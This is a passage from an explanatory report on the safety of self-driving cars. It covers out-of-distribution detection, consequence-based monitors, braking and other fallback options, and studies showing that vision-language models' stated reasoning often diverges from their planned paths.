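- **Clearly different inputs.** The theory supports detection when unfamiliar images differ obviously from familiar ones in both content and style. A photograph of a house number is very different from one of a horse, but a person pushing a bicycle is much closer to the pedestrians and cyclists in a training set.

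Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic. The usual definition of learnability requires a single amount of data to be enough in every possible situation. If the amount may differ between situations, detection becomes learnable in several of the cases considered impossible. This is an improvement in theory, but a developer who does not know which situation applies still cannot say in advance how much data is enough.

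Another option is to collect some unfamiliar inputs without labelling them. In *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, Creighton (2018) interviewed the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team developed such a method. Suppose a sample of 10,000 objects from the road contains 1,000 unknown ones, though nobody knows which. If the detector flags 4% of known objects at a given threshold, it should flag about 360 of the 9,000 known objects in the sample. If it flags 1,300 objects in total, the other 940 or so must be unknown, which means it has caught about 94% of the 1,000 unknown objects. The developer can then lower the threshold until this estimate reaches 99%.

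The developer has to estimate the number of unknown objects, but an overestimate is safe. If the developer assumed 1,200 instead of 1,000, the same calculation would give a detection rate of only 79%. The developer would then lower the threshold further than necessary, which would cause more false alarms.

The method works much worse when unknown objects are very rare. If 1 in 10,000 objects were unknown, the sample would contain about one, while the number of flagged known objects would vary by about 20 from sample to sample by chance. The guarantee also covers only unknown objects like those in the sample.

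Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere, which fits the finding that detectors rank differently on different road benchmarks.

### Asking whether the surprise matters

LARAD's mistakes include flagging distant mountains because no such landscape appeared in its training scenes, even though a car has no reason to brake for them. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole system. Their example is a delivery drone that fails to detect both a distant bird of an unknown kind and a nearby tree. The same component makes both errors, but the drone is much more likely to hit the tree.

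A monitor built on this principle would check whether the uncertainty could change what the car should do. For example, Uber's software kept switching between labels for Elaine Herzberg. Without settling on one, it could have predicted a path for each label and another from her observed movement, and slowed down if any of them crossed the car's path. A monitor can also compare sensors, and treat a solid lidar return in the lane as urgent if the camera software reports an empty road.

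Tying alarms to consequences also helps with the base-rate problem. Suppose only 1 in 500 of the 49,995 false alarms concerns something in or near the car's path, compared with 40 of the 95 real ones. About 100 false alarms and 40 real ones remain, so 29% are real instead of 0.19%. (The two shares are invented.)

*nuReasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to collecting driving data. An AI model rates recorded clips from 1 to 10, and a clip with a rare object gets a high rating only if the object makes the car respond, for instance by braking. If the object has no effect on the drive, the clip gets no more than 4. The model might therefore rate a clip too low if the driver failed to respond to something dangerous.

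Monitors that run in the car have a similar weakness, because they rely on the software's own estimate of the consequences. A car that mistakes deep water for a wet road will calculate that driving on is harmless. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that existing monitors are often rules of thumb and that engineers often cannot verify them under distribution shift. The sensible compromise is to rank alarms by their estimated consequences, but to be cautious about dismissing any alarm whose consequences the software cannot estimate.

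### Choosing a fallback

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, the system needs a response that is safer than carrying on. The main options work in different circumstances:

| Fallback | When it works well | When it fails or adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for any solid object in the path | Sensors can locate the object, whatever it is | The object is harmless, or the hazard is water or a closed lane |
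| Slow down | The car has time to gather more information | The hazard is already close |
| Stop in the lane | Traffic behind can stop too | The road is icy or fast, or the car is on a level crossing |
| Pull over | The shoulder is clear | A person may be under or beside the car |
| Ask a remote human | The car is stationary or has plenty of time | The hazard is seconds away, or many cars ask at once |
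| Ask for a passcode | The user can wait | The system has already accepted a fake |

Braking for any unclassified object in the path is the most direct protection against a gap in the training data, because it does not depend on recognition. However, it also makes the car brake unnecessarily for things like the newspaper in Dietterich's example, which human drivers recognise as harmless. Uber tried to avoid unnecessary braking by delaying emergency braking for one second, but the delay removed most of the protection. A better approach is to start braking gently at once and brake harder if the evidence of a hazard gets stronger.

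Dietterich suggests "removing energy from the system" as a general rule. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing from 40 to 20 mph removes three-quarters of it and gives the sensors more time. But he warns that stopping can be dangerous, for example if a car brakes on an icy road with other cars close behind.

A dry road with a car following too closely is dangerous enough. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) with another car 20 metres behind. The driverless car brakes at 7 m/s², and the other driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes just as hard. From that point, the gap t seconds after the driverless car starts braking is:

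gap = 20 − 3.5t² + 3.5(t − 1.5)²

The gap reaches zero after about 2.7 seconds, when the car behind is still going about 10.5 m/s (23 mph) faster than the driverless car. If the driverless car brakes at 3 m/s² and the other driver still brakes at 7 m/s², the gap never falls below 14 metres. The gentler stop takes 67 metres rather than 29, so the car can brake this gently only if it detects the hazard early. On ice, where tyres may allow only 1 m/s², stopping from this speed takes 200 metres.

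Hard braking is still right if a person is 30 metres ahead, because a collision between two cars is usually less deadly than hitting a pedestrian at 45 mph. But if 526 out of 527 alarms are false, always braking hard could cause more injuries than it prevents. The detector's accuracy therefore matters as much for choosing a fallback as for noticing the hazard.

The place where a system stops matters too. Sinha and colleagues note that landing, the seemingly obvious response for a drone with unreliable vision, can put it on a busy road. A car that stops on a level crossing because it cannot identify something ahead has made its situation much worse. Pulling over might avoid that, but a self-driving car in San Francisco dragged a woman underneath it while pulling over.

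A remote human can often make sense of a scene that the software can't, but not fast enough to prevent a crash. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in the five seconds it might take someone to connect, look and answer. Remote help is therefore suited to deciding how a stationary car should continue. It is also practical only if false alarms are rare. If a fleet meets a million inputs a day and each of the 50,090 alarms in the earlier example takes a person 30 seconds, reviewing them would take 52 eight-hour shifts a day, and only 95 of the alarms would be real cases. Snow or a storm would also trigger requests from many cars at once.

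The passcode is the easiest of these fallbacks to justify, because a locked phone can wait safely and a moving car cannot.

### Can a model from outside driving reason about new scenes?

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is trained on huge numbers of images and texts, mostly from the internet, and can answer questions about a picture. Driving logs may not include any examples of a wardrobe on a trolley, but the internet has many pictures of wardrobes and trolleys, and many texts about what happens when heavy things fall over. A car with such a model might predict that the wardrobe could tip into its lane. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) calls VLMs promising for long-tail (rare) driving situations because of their common sense.

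*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a thousand unusual scenarios, including road closures, accidents and roadworks. The models had to describe what the car should do and plan its path. A plan like an expert driver's scored up to 10, a reasonable plan at the wrong speed up to 7, and a safe plan that ignored the navigation instruction up to 4. A crash scored 0.

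| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Older driving model, no stated reasoning | 3.29 |
| DMAD | Older driving model, no stated reasoning | 3.52 |
| AutoVLA | Driving model with reasoning | 3.13 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with reasoning | 5.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 |

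The strongest support for the claim is that the general-purpose models beat both older driving models without any special training in driving. The comparison is not entirely fair to the older models, because the researchers did not adapt them to the new recordings. AutoVLA also shows that adding reasoning does not guarantee an improvement, and the best score was only about half the maximum.

Whether the stated reasoning produced the better driving is much less clear. The researchers compared the steering and speed changes described in each model's reasoning with the path it planned, and found some disagreement in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. For example, the reasoning might include slowing down for a closed lane while the planned path continued at the same speed. When the researchers hid Alpamayo 2's reasoning from the part that plans the path, the model's score rose slightly,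 from 5.06 to 5.10. Its advantage must therefore come from something else, such as better visual features or more training data.

The written reasoning was often good, though. For eight of the ten models with reasoning, a path built directly from the actions the model described scored better than the path it planned itself. Much of their problem was turning a sensible description into movement, which engineers may find easier to fix than a lack of common sense. The exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, whose planned paths scored better than the ones built from their descriptions.

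Other road users in the test did not react to the planned paths, so it could not show whether a model would recover from its own mistakes. The test's score had a correlation of 0.59 with a score from full simulation, so it accounts for only about 35% of the variation in that score. Roadworks and accidents are rare in driving data but not absent from it, so a stronger test of the claim would use scenes confirmed to be missing from a model's driving data, and compare versions of the model with and without the general training.

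Critics doubt that VLMs use the image properly. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small, openly available models yes-or-no questions about 520 driving images. The best answered 78% of the questions on bad weather and 80% of those on junctions correctly. But when the researchers reversed the weather questions, for example by adding the word "not", five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The models also gave confident driving advice when the researchers replaced the image with a blank. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) had similarly found that VLMs gave plausible but unsupported answers when images were badly degraded.

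The researchers also turned clear scenes into fog, rain or snow, and the models changed their answers only 29% of the time on average. This is limited evidence of a fault, because fog should change the answer to a question about headlights but not necessarily to one about whether a car is ahead. The models tested are also far smaller than the best models of 2026, and one, Qwen2.5-VL, got 73% of the reversed weather questions right, so the failures may be specific to weaker models. Still, a blank image is a crude version of an unfamiliar input, and a model that confidently answers a question about one has the same fault as the classifier that labelled a train a billboard.

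Training a general model to drive might also erase some of the knowledge that makes it useful. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) presents a set of 1,000 rare scenes for measuring how much models forget during this training.

Vision-language models (VLMs) may be more immediately useful for improving anomaly detectors than for planning. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) used features from a VLM to help a detector recognise ordinary background. This raised the detector's average precision on the Lost and Found dataset from 46.0% to 69.5%, largely by reducing false alarms. A car that is already slowing down could also use a VLM to predict what an unfamiliar object might do next. If the prediction is late or wrong, the car has at least lost some speed and can still brake for anything solid in its path.
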